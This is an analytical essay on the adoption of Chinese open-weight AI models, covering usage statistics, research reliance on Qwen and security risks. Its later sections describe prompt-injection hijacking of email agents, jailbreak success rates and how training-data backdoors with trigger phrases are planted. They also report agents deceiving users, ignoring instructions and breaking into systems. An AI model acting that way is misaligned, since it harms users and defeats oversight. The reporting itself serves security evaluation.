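People often quote OpenRouter percentages as if they were all shares of the same thing. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports the Chinese share from the 100-trillion-token study. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) passes on a Bloomberg count of American companies, and Uren gives the figure from the House report. The totals behind these shares differ:

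| Period | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, weekly average | 13% for Chinese open models | All tokens, open and closed | ARY News |
| May to September 2025 | 20% for open models from any country | All tokens, open and closed | Nagle and Yue |
| January 2026 | 72.7% for Chinese models | Tokens of the ten most-used open models | Lambert and Brand |
| July 2026 | About 60% for Chinese models | Tokens used by American companies | eWeek |
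| August 2026 | 60% for open models, most of them Chinese | Token requests from America | Uren |

The 13% and 72.7% figures are compatible because, by the end of 2025, Chinese developers had most of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, while closed models still had most of the traffic overall. The change was fast. Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share of open-model tokens at 2.8% in November 2024, and Meta's share fell from 37% to zero between January and August 2025.

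The last two rows measure different things. The House figure of 60% includes American and European open models, so if "most" of it is Chinese, the Chinese share could be anything above 30%. The Bloomberg figure covers only Chinese models. Both still imply a large shift by American users toward Chinese models within a year, since eWeek quotes another estimate that Chinese models had less than 10% of American companies' tokens in the summer of 2025. This is better evidence for the second premise than the download totals, because it shows Americans choosing Chinese models when American ones are available on the same service.

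Lambert and Brand argue that the flaws in download counts are less serious than they might seem, because every other source of usage data shows the same trend. The trend does hold across sources when models are grouped by country, but the ranking of companies depends on the measure. Qwen dominates downloads and derivatives, while DeepSeek had the largest share of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in January 2026. Xiaomi was second with 27%, about a month after releasing the model that accounted for its share, and had no comparable presence in the download figures.

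Open models have also gained share on a second routing service, the AI Gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open models processed 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June. DeepSeek's models alone processed 22.6%. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the open share reached a record 62% on 22 August and was about half over the latest two months. Only about one in eight of the gateway's business customers was running an open model in production in June, so a few heavy users may account for much of the volume.

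Open models accounted for under 4% of the same customers' spending on the gateway in June. That share rose to 8.6% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, and over 90% of the growth went to models from Moonshot and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

Closed companies look strongest when share is measured by revenue. People usually cite 96% as closed models' share of OpenRouter revenue, a figure based on Nagle and Yue's data for May to September 2025. Their paper gives the share as "over 95%", and Nagle rounds it to 96% in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

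Closed models' 96% share of revenue follows almost entirely from two other numbers in the paper. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens and cost six times as much on average. If an open token costs one unit, 80 closed tokens bring in 480 units and 20 open tokens bring in 20, and 480 out of 500 is 96%. The revenue share therefore adds no information about how much people use open models. It mostly reflects how cheap competition among hosts has made them. The payments also go first to the company that hosts the model, which may be American even when the model is Chinese.

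Nagle and Yue also found that users often chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests, which fits the first premise less well. They suggest that switching costs, trust in familiar brands or wariness of foreign models might explain this, but they could not separate these causes. In 2025, better price and performance were not enough to make most customers switch. The 2026 figures from OpenRouter and Vercel suggest that this reluctance has weakened, at least among people who use routing services.

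Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports data from Ramp, which handles corporate spending. In July 2026, 6.1% of Ramp's customers that bought any AI were paying a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. This measure misses companies that run models themselves, and some of the 6.1% may be using American open models.

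### Why three American companies chose Chinese models

Company cases can show why a business picked a model, which the statistics leave out. House Homeland Security Committee staff reviewed internal evaluation records and written answers from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Cost and flexibility mattered to all three companies, but they used the models differently.

Airbnb built its customer-service agent with Qwen, which its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap", according to Jones (2026) in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. It also used other suppliers' models. CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports that Airbnb was using 13 models in 2025, including some from OpenAI and Google. Chesky said the company used OpenAI's newest models but seldom with customers, because others were faster and cheaper.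 Airbnb later told the House committees investigating its use of Chinese AI that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility".

In March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, the coding model inside Cursor, and claimed that it performed comparably to the top OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost. It disclosed only later that the base model was Kimi K2.5.

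Neither Uren nor Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names the Chinese models that DoorDash runs. Smalley reports that the three companies use Chinese models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory, and the last is presumably DoorDash's use. In their July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen already accepted that American companies might choose Chinese open models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization", according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

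These are ordinary commercial reasons, and they support the first premise well. They don't show how common the practice is, because the committees picked companies that were already using Chinese models. A better-known figure is usually misquoted. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told The Economist that 80% of start-ups pitching to the firm with open models were using Chinese ones. CIW News first applies the 80% to all American AI start-ups, then explains Casado's clarification further down. Only 20% to 30% of applicants used open models, so 16% to 24% of all applicants used Chinese ones.

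Companies abroad mix models too. Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* reports that OCBC, a large Singaporean bank, built about 30 internal tools on open models. It used Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to help write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. Because OCBC uses both American and Chinese models, a survey asking which country's AI it had chosen would not produce a useful answer.

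### What makes a model American or Chinese

All the national shares depend on a rule for assigning models to countries. Lambert and Brand use the headquarters of the organisation that released the model, which they call an imperfect proxy. Even this simple rule is hard to apply. Their American list includes AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, and their European list includes Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York. Their three regions also leave out South Korea, which had three models on Hugging Face's trending page at once in February 2026. These problems are too small to change the main result, but models that contain another company's weights pose a bigger one.

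Composer 2 is American by the headquarters rule, although its starting weights came from a developer in Beijing. Anysphere keeps Composer 2's weights private, so the model appears in no count of downloads or derivatives, and the Chinese totals omit one of the most prominent American uses of a Chinese base model.

Rakuten AI 3.0, built on DeepSeek, is also hard to assign to one country, as are Sea-Lion and the Tokyo company Abeja's Japanese model, both built on Qwen. Counting them as Japanese and Singaporean makes the market look more varied than it is, but counting them as simply Chinese ignores the work of local teams, which in Sea-Lion's case was the purpose of the project.

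Some American open models are also built on Chinese ones. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, and Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1. Both are further-trained versions of DeepSeek R1 and would count as American under the headquarters rule. Conversely, DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's outputs, which counts as Chinese under Lambert and Brand's rule. Users had downloaded it 4.6 million times by May 2026.

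No single rule settles these cases, because the concerns behind the third premise depend on different facts about a model. Someone worried about a hidden flaw needs to know where the base weights came from, since further training may leave the flaw in place. Someone worried about political content also needs to know about later training, which Perplexity used to make R1 answer questions that Beijing censors. The confidentiality of users' data depends on who runs the server. A researcher who wants to know whom developers will rely on for the next version would do best to count by base model, and by that count the Chinese lead is larger than in the download figures.

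Washington is considering rules that would make a product's base model easier to identify. Smalley reports that the House committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components inside an AI product. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* says the administration has discussed making companies publicly disclose that they use Chinese models, mainly to discourage their use. Either rule could give researchers their first systematic data on private derivatives, if suppliers know what their own suppliers used.

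Mint reports that Anysphere has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which bought the company in August 2026, develops the Grok models with Cursor's help and could supply a replacement base model. If Anysphere switches, no public count of downloads or derivatives will show it.

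## Academic research built on Chinese base models

Anysphere can probably replace Kimi with a model from its new owner, but few universities can afford to train a capable model from scratch. University groups that study how models learn therefore have to download one, and they increasingly choose Alibaba's Qwen family. Nathan Lambert's case for American open models relies heavily on this dependence.

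### What researchers do with the weights

For *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), McGinness, Pagendam and Offner used a language model to read all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. About 40% of the papers used large language models, 24% used open ones and 22% fine-tuned a model. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but their customers have little control over the training method, which is often what researchers want to study.

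Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is the most popular example. The model attempts a problem several times. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The method needs no human judges or second scoring model, so a university can afford it. DeepSeek used it to train R1. Researchers who want to vary the rewards, or the rule that turns rewards into changes in the weights, need access to the weights.

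Researchers also need base models to find out what further training did. By comparing the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token before and after that training, they can estimate whether it taught the model something new or strengthened what the model already tended to write.

Experiments on closed models are harder to repeat. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) cites a finding that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted within three months. When a developer withdraws a model, scientists have to move to a successor whose outputs may not be comparable.

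### Why many of them chose Qwen

Meta set the pattern with the first Llama models, which came in several sizes, some small enough for researchers to fine-tune on popular graphics processors. Alibaba followed this pattern but gained little at first. According to Interconnects, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family had twice as many models as the comparable Llama 2 family, but about 10 million downloads, against 60 million for Llama 2.

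Lambert and Brand date the change to Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, just before RLVR became fashionable. It was unusually good at mathematics and code, the two subjects in which a program can most easily check an answer. The family ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, so a student could try an idea on one graphics processor and then test whether it held at larger sizes. Alibaba also published many of the models in both a base version, which had only its initial training on text, and a version further trained to follow instructions. Researchers who study that second stage need the base version as a clean starting point. The licences were simpler than Meta's, and Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* adds that Alibaba updated the models often.

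Lambert thinks this was deliberate. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, he writes that Chinese developers are "actively trying to develop mindshare with Western developers" and that Qwen offers great tools for research. Alibaba may have wanted influence, but a company seeking only commercial customers would also have reason to release many model sizes under simple licences.

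### The share of research that uses Qwen

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most detailed count, which separates papers that used one family of models from papers that used several. In 2026, most single-family papers used a closed model, while 44.0% used an open-weight family. Half of those open-weight papers, or 22.0% of all single-family papers, used Qwen. Google's Gemma had 1.9%, OpenAI's gpt-oss had 0.7%, and all other open families, including Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, had a combined 19.4%.

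Qwen appears in 62.1% of the papers that used several model families, but this is weaker evidence of dependence, since researchers who compare ten models may include Qwen only for completeness. The exact shares also depend on how software extracts model names from papers, and an earlier extraction for the same study showed an even heavier concentration in Chinese models.

These figures don't isolate American researchers, but a WIRED count of more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers does, as summarised in The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). Qwen was part of more than 60 papers by American authors, while Llama was a key element of more than 100 from Chinese institutions. McGinness and colleagues estimate that about 1,270 papers at NeurIPS 2025 used open models, so 60 is a small number. However, authors submitted those papers in May 2025, just after Qwen3 came out, and American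 use has probably grown since.

One count still puts Llama ahead of Qwen. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model*, an automated search of titles and abstracts, finds Llama in 1.92% of AI papers from the third quarter of 2026, up to 24 August, and Qwen in 1.30%. Abstracts often don't name the model used in the experiments, so the search is a better measure of which models researchers write about than of which they use.

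Dependence on Chinese models is supposedly greatest in RLVR research, but the only evidence is the impressions of people who know the field well. Lambert wrote in 2025 that researchers had done this work "largely" on Qwen. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, say that research on mathematical reasoning focuses "predominantly" on Qwen2.5. Neither source gives a percentage.

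### The dispute over memorised problems

Three well-known American results from 2025 used Qwen2.5. Yiping Wang of the University of Washington and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a single example could improve a model's mathematics. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found that a model improved when they rewarded it for confidence, without checking whether it was right. *Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, reported that Qwen's scores on standard mathematics tests rose even when rewards were random. Lambert was one of Shao's co-authors, so he has depended on Qwen in his own research.

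Findings like these encouraged the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has. But random rewards did little or nothing for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, considered two explanations. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that even useless feedback improves its results, or its initial training data might have included the test problems and answers, a fault known as contamination.

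To look for contamination, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and asked it to continue. A model that has never seen the problem should rarely finish the question word for word. The table gives the share of problems whose text each model finished exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
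| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often without having seen what the question asked. It could complete problems from the 2024 AIME, an annual American math contest, but not from the 2025 AIME, which did not exist when Alibaba released Qwen2.5. This is strong evidence that the older tests were in its training data.

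Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward experiment on problems Qwen could not have seen. They wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen on problems of five and ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains that faded as the problems got longer, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

They also suggest how a random reward could bring out a memorised answer. The training rule sets limits 20% either side of a token's old probability. On average, random rewards push the probability up if it has fallen below the lower limit and down if it has risen above the upper one. If the old probability was 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the probability ends up roughly where it started. If it was 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so random rewards can only push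 it up. They therefore reinforce whatever the model was already nearly sure of, and on a memorised problem that is the memorised answer.

The evidence that Qwen memorised the tests is stronger than the evidence that memorisation caused the gains. The arithmetic problems are not only new but also a different kind of problem from the contest ones. Wu and colleagues also had to change the reward, giving partial credit for near misses, because a model almost never matches a long decimal exactly. A more direct test would compare the gains on the MATH-500 problems Qwen could complete with the gains on those it could not. Shao and colleagues instead explained the gains by suggesting that the training strengthened useful habits Qwen already had, such as reasoning by writing computer code.

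Two leading AI conferences published different explanations of the conflicting results in 2026. AAAI published the contamination paper, according to the references in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026). ICLR published *Mirage or Method?*, which attributes the conflict to how well a model already suits the task. Under either explanation, an experiment on Qwen alone can mislead. A reader of only the early papers might have concluded that reward quality hardly matters, which is false for Llama and apparently false for Qwen on new problems.

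Alibaba could have shortened the dispute by publishing Qwen's training data, since anyone could then have searched it for the test problems. Researchers can search the training data of fully open models such as the Allen Institute's Olmo. With Qwen, the Fudan group had to infer the data's contents from the text the model could reproduce.

### Findings that hold for only one family

Even researchers who know about the contamination problem have trouble avoiding Qwen. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) ruled out Qwen2.5 because of possible contamination and Llama because its performance was unstable and sometimes got worse during reinforcement learning. It used Qwen3 instead, but Wu and colleagues had found similar signs of memorisation in that model too.

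Results can also differ within the Qwen family. In *SSRL* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to teach models to search their own knowledge, Qwen3 generally did worse than the older Qwen2.5. The paper suggests that heavy training on mathematics and code may have made Qwen3 harder to adapt to other work, though the format its prompts required might also be to blame.

Some authors acknowledge the limits of studying a single model family. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) used one Qwen model for its main experiments, warned that its conclusions might not carry over to other families, and added some results on Llama. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied only the Qwen2.5 family.

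Besides testing a second model family, researchers can guard against false conclusions by testing more domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) used only Qwen2.5 models but trained them in six domains instead of the usual mathematics and code. Several accepted conclusions varied by domain, including the idea that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing knowledge. Some of the errors therefore came from narrow tests, and researchers could have caught them without changing models.

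### Whether Alibaba will keep releasing models

Qwen lost several of its senior people in early 2026. Hui Binyuan, who led its coding work, left in January, and Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* reports he went to Meta. On 2 March the team published four small Qwen3.5 models. Two days later Lin Junyang, its technical lead, announced his resignation, and Yu Bowen, who ran the later stages of training, left too. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, credits Lin with a key part in Qwen's open releases since 2024 and hopes Qwen3.5 will not be the team's "swan song".

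Accounts differ on why the head of Qwen resigned. Willison thought the trigger was a reorganisation that put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge, but had not confirmed it. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, quotes a source who blamed Alibaba's practice of setting teams to compete on the same project. CnTechPost (2026), in *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring*, reports that the departures came while Alibaba was trying to balance open models against making money from AI.

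Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, accepted Lin's resignation on 5 March and said that the company would spend more on AI research and keep its open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). Alibaba also continued to release model weights. *RAP* (2026), a September paper on predicting research trends, links to the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on Hugging Face.

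The fear that Qwen would close after Lin left has not come true so far. In the longer term, though, Alibaba could keep its promise and still stop publishing the versions researchers need most, such as small models or base versions. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers are still working out how to profit from open models, and that Beijing's support, which has helped them considerably, may not last.

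### Whether the supplier's nationality matters

If Alibaba stopped releasing models tomorrow, laboratories could still repeat their experiments on the Qwen models they have already downloaded, but old models become less relevant. Trišović tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them. Scientific use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, while use of those released in 2023 peaked after about 18 months. These estimates can include only models whose use has already peaked, so they may exaggerate how much sooner recent models peak. Release year also predicted a model's useful life better than whether its weights were open did. Lambert's worry is therefore more about the next model than the current one. He feared that academics could have plenty of computing power but only outdated models to study.

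Scientists have long relied on foreign instruments, and Chinese AI researchers have used Llama. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers, suggests that cooperation helps both countries. American researchers made prominent discoveries using Qwen, which was free, and a Chinese group then found a serious problem with some of those discoveries.

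That problem came from secrecy about training data, which American companies also practise. Llama shows milder signs of contamination. Given 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama 3.1 8B completed 17.8% of them word for word, against 5% on the newer LiveMathBench. If an American company released a model family like Qwen without its training data, researchers would gain a second supplier and a way to check results found in only one family, but they would still have to guess about contamination.

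Researchers might not use a new American model. Gemma and gpt-oss are both American and free to download, but in 2026 they accounted for a combined 2.6% of papers that used a single model family. A challenger would probably have to match the many sizes, base versions and strong mathematics that drew researchers to Qwen. Switching would also mean extra work, since a new experiment on a different family is harder to compare with the many that researchers have already run on Qwen.

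## Security risks of building on Chinese weights

University groups that rely on Qwen worry mostly about losing their supplier, while members of Congress worry about the security of the Chinese models that American companies already run. When the House committees opened their investigation in spring 2026, John Moolenaar said that these models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" and that their developers could hand customers' data to the Chinese government, as Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports. People who make this case often treat four separate claims as one: data flows to China, outsiders can easily trick the models, the models write unsafe code, and they contain backdoors. Each claim has different evidence behind it and calls for a different remedy.

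### Data sent to China

The best-known accusation about data concerns DeepSeek's own service. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

That accusation does not apply to weights that a company downloads and runs on its own server. A separate program combines the weights with the user's text to compute an answer. The weights cannot open a network connection, so the company can disconnect the server from the internet and the model will still run. Moolenaar's warning about data from Airbnb and Anysphere therefore applies only if those companies use the Chinese developers' servers.

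Running the model privately still leaves two smaller ways for data to escape. Some file formats for weights can hold program code, which runs when someone loads the file. Uren reports that DoorDash told the House committees it accepts only secure formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Someone could also trick an AI agent, a model connected to tools such as email or a web browser, into sending data out.

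### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. Agent hijacking is an attack by a third party, who inserts malicious instructions into data that the agent will read, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For example, if an employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, a hijacked agent might follow an instruction in one message to forward the latest login code to a stranger. Hijacking is usually the greater danger to a company because the agent already has the employee's permissions. Jailbreaks matter to a company mainly when it offers the model to the public.

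In September 2025 CAISI published the test that most American critics of Chinese models still cite. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. The table combines the main result with details that TechRepublic and Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* took from the full evaluation.

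| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Detailed help with phishing, malware and similar tasks under public jailbreaks | 95–100% | 5–12% | TechRepublic |
| Hijacked agents that tried to steal login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | TechRepublic |
| Hijacked agents that sent phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (GPT-5) | Cybernews |

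Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times likelier to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Those American models were GPT-5 and Opus 4, both closed, according to the Manhattan Institute. The rates in the table are more informative than this ratio, since a rise from 0.1% to 1.2% would also be twelvefold. A company could not safely give its email to an agent that an attacker can hijack more than a third of the time.

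CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had an interest in the result. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also carried out an instruction in the AI Action Plan, which had already made the case for American models. But CAISI has since published results that suit its department less well. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and in July 2026 CAISI found that a Chinese model resisted every published hijacking attack the agency tried on it.

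CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents could hijack AI models in a simulated workplace. For each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, the testers chose from 31 published attacks the one that worked best in a trial round, then used it on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that keeps writing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the American closed ones. This ranking is less certain because the experiment covered only one malicious task, hidden in one place. Z.ai may have trained the model against the published attacks, which would explain why it did better on those than on new ones. Such training would stop most amateurs, but a determined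 attacker might still succeed.

CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus as the public receives them, with their developers' additional safeguards, including classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. It tested GLM-5.2 as downloaded, with no added safeguards. This is a fair comparison of the products, but it doesn't show which weights are more secure. A company that runs GLM-5.2 can add its own filters, and CAISI did not measure how much they would help.

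GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software but stated no malicious purpose. Since users can strip refusals out of open weights, these results matter more for misuse by criminals than for the safety of a company that adopts the model.

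Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, also followed instructions unreliably. Anthropic, which sells a competing product, found that it refused blunt malicious requests but complied in 64% of cases when the request came with a misleading cover story, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Irregular, an AI security company, explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This matters to companies that rely on written rules to constrain an agent.

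American models break rules too. Irregular had already seen closed models draw on memorised code, although the instructions in those tests did not forbid it. By September 2026 Reuters had found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that there was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control, unlike agents at American companies. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

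### Unsafe code

A coding model can harm a company without any attacker if it writes programs with security flaws. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, tests whether politically sensitive words in a request make such flaws more likely. Researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of a sentence about who wanted the code, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These added words had nothing to do with the coding itself. The researchers sent each combination to DeepSeek-R1 five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and did the same with other models.

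When the prompt included no added context, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. A Western open model scored 16% on the same test, according to Lawfare, so R1 was ordinary by this standard. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2%. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

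CrowdStrike's figure of "up to 50%" is a relative increase. The rise from 19% to 27.2% is about eight percentage points, or 43% of the starting rate. There were only 250 answers for each version of the sentence, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra flawed programs. A gap of that size could appear by luck in one or two of 120 comparisons. The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence, but the case is stronger because several topics sensitive to the Chinese government had the same effect.

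Another language model scored the answers. A CrowdStrike employee checked 85 of its judgements and found that it identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time. Random scoring mistakes would usually hide a difference between two groups of answers, so they are unlikely to have created this one. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, and R1 repeatedly produced software with severe flaws. The published example didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page. The flaws were much milder when the researchers asked for a football fan club's website.

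CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for these groups. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with negative things. This might make its answers worse in unrelated ways, including the quality of its code. Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it.

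Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (June 2026) tested whether AI models write worse code when the user works for the US government. The consulting firm compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scoring the flaws in each model's code first without a stated user and then with a prompt that named a federal agency. According to Fox News, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 130% worse with the agency in the prompt, MiniMax M2.5 20% worse and DeepSeek V4-Pro 5% worse. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's improved by 18%.

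Booz Allen correctly reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the government, but this count gives DeepSeek's 5% increase the same weight as Qwen's 130%, and the firm published no margins of error. Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs in its technical appendix but could score only 1,016 of them, because the models refused so many requests. If the scored runs were spread evenly across the five models and 27 versions of the prompt, each pairing would have about eight, covering several different tasks. Booz Allen repeated its most important tests up to 15 times, so the Qwen result is probably based on more than eight runs.

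The study's comparisons also limit what it can show. Its prompts included one for a Chinese government agency, but the published charts on code quality give only the change for an American one. The charts therefore do not rule out that Qwen writes worse code for any government, or whenever a prompt describes the user. The only American model tested was closed and expensive, so the study cannot separate the effect of a model being Chinese from the effect of its being cheap and open.

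Booz Allen recommends that the government ban Chinese models from its systems and from critical infrastructure, and it promotes its own ability to test foreign models. The firm acknowledges that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and that none of the models put a backdoor in the code they wrote. Kimi K2.5, the one Chinese model whose code did not get worse, is the base of Cursor's Composer 2.

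### Origin, openness or training effort

The differences in these tests could come from the developer's country, the release of the weights or how much work the developer put into security. OpenAI's gpt-oss helps distinguish these causes because it is American and has open weights. According to the Manhattan Institute, it matched or beat every DeepSeek model at resisting hijacking in CAISI's 2025 tests. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't make a model easy to hijack.

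The developer's country does not fully explain the results either. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek R1 are both Chinese, but the published attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, while attacks on R1 succeeded in more than a third of the login-code tests. In Booz Allen's results, Kimi is much closer to Claude than to Qwen. The Manhattan Institute suggests that weak resistance to jailbreaks is "perhaps a deliberate decision" by China, but a simpler explanation is that DeepSeek gave security little attention in 2025. A company hoping to sell AI agents gains nothing if strangers can control them, and GLM-5.2 came out less than a year after CAISI's report on DeepSeek.

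Training effort best explains these results, although nobody has measured it directly. This explanation implies that the figures will go out of date. In 2026 the Manhattan Institute still used the DeepSeek figures to describe Chinese models in general. CAISI's published findings on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two later Chinese models, covered their abilities but not their resistance to hijacking. A better comparison would run the same attacks on Chinese and American open models of similar age and size, all without added safeguards.

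If training to satisfy Chinese law caused the bias CrowdStrike found, the developer's country probably matters. But checking where a model's base weights came from would not always reveal the problem. CrowdStrike also tested DeepSeek's version of Meta's Llama, which often showed the bias more strongly than R1, so a company that banned Chinese base models could still adopt a biased model. A company that builds on Qwen might train some of the bias away, though it would have to test whether that worked.

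### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. A coding model might write sound programs for years but leave out a password check whenever the prompt names a certain power company. In CrowdStrike's finding, the sensitive words made flaws somewhat more common, probably without anyone intending it. Someone would have to plant a backdoor deliberately, so the loyalties of the model's developer would matter a great deal.

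Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. They write documents in which a rare phrase is always followed by the behaviour they want, and a model trained on these documents learns to produce that behaviour when it sees the phrase. Because the phrase almost never occurs anywhere else, the rest of the training data doesn't weaken the link, and the model behaves normally in ordinary use. Research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, cited by the Manhattan Institute, found that as few as 250 such documents can be enough.

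The finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor is a concern for American models too. Developers everywhere train on text from the public web, and someone with no connection to a developer might get that many documents into its training data. The low number matters little for a Chinese developer that wanted a backdoor in its own model, because it would control all the training data and could add as many documents as it liked.

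Users can't find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. A careful reviewer could spot a line in an ordinary program that skips the password check for one customer, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and researchers cannot yet work out from those numbers everything the model would do. Checking a file's hash shows only that the file is the one the developer published.

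Testing has a similar limit, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If a model recognises 100,000 tokens, there are 100 billion billion possible four-token triggers, and testing a million per second would take about three million years. Researchers can narrow the search, for instance by looking for small changes in the input that cause a sudden change in behaviour, but finding nothing does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

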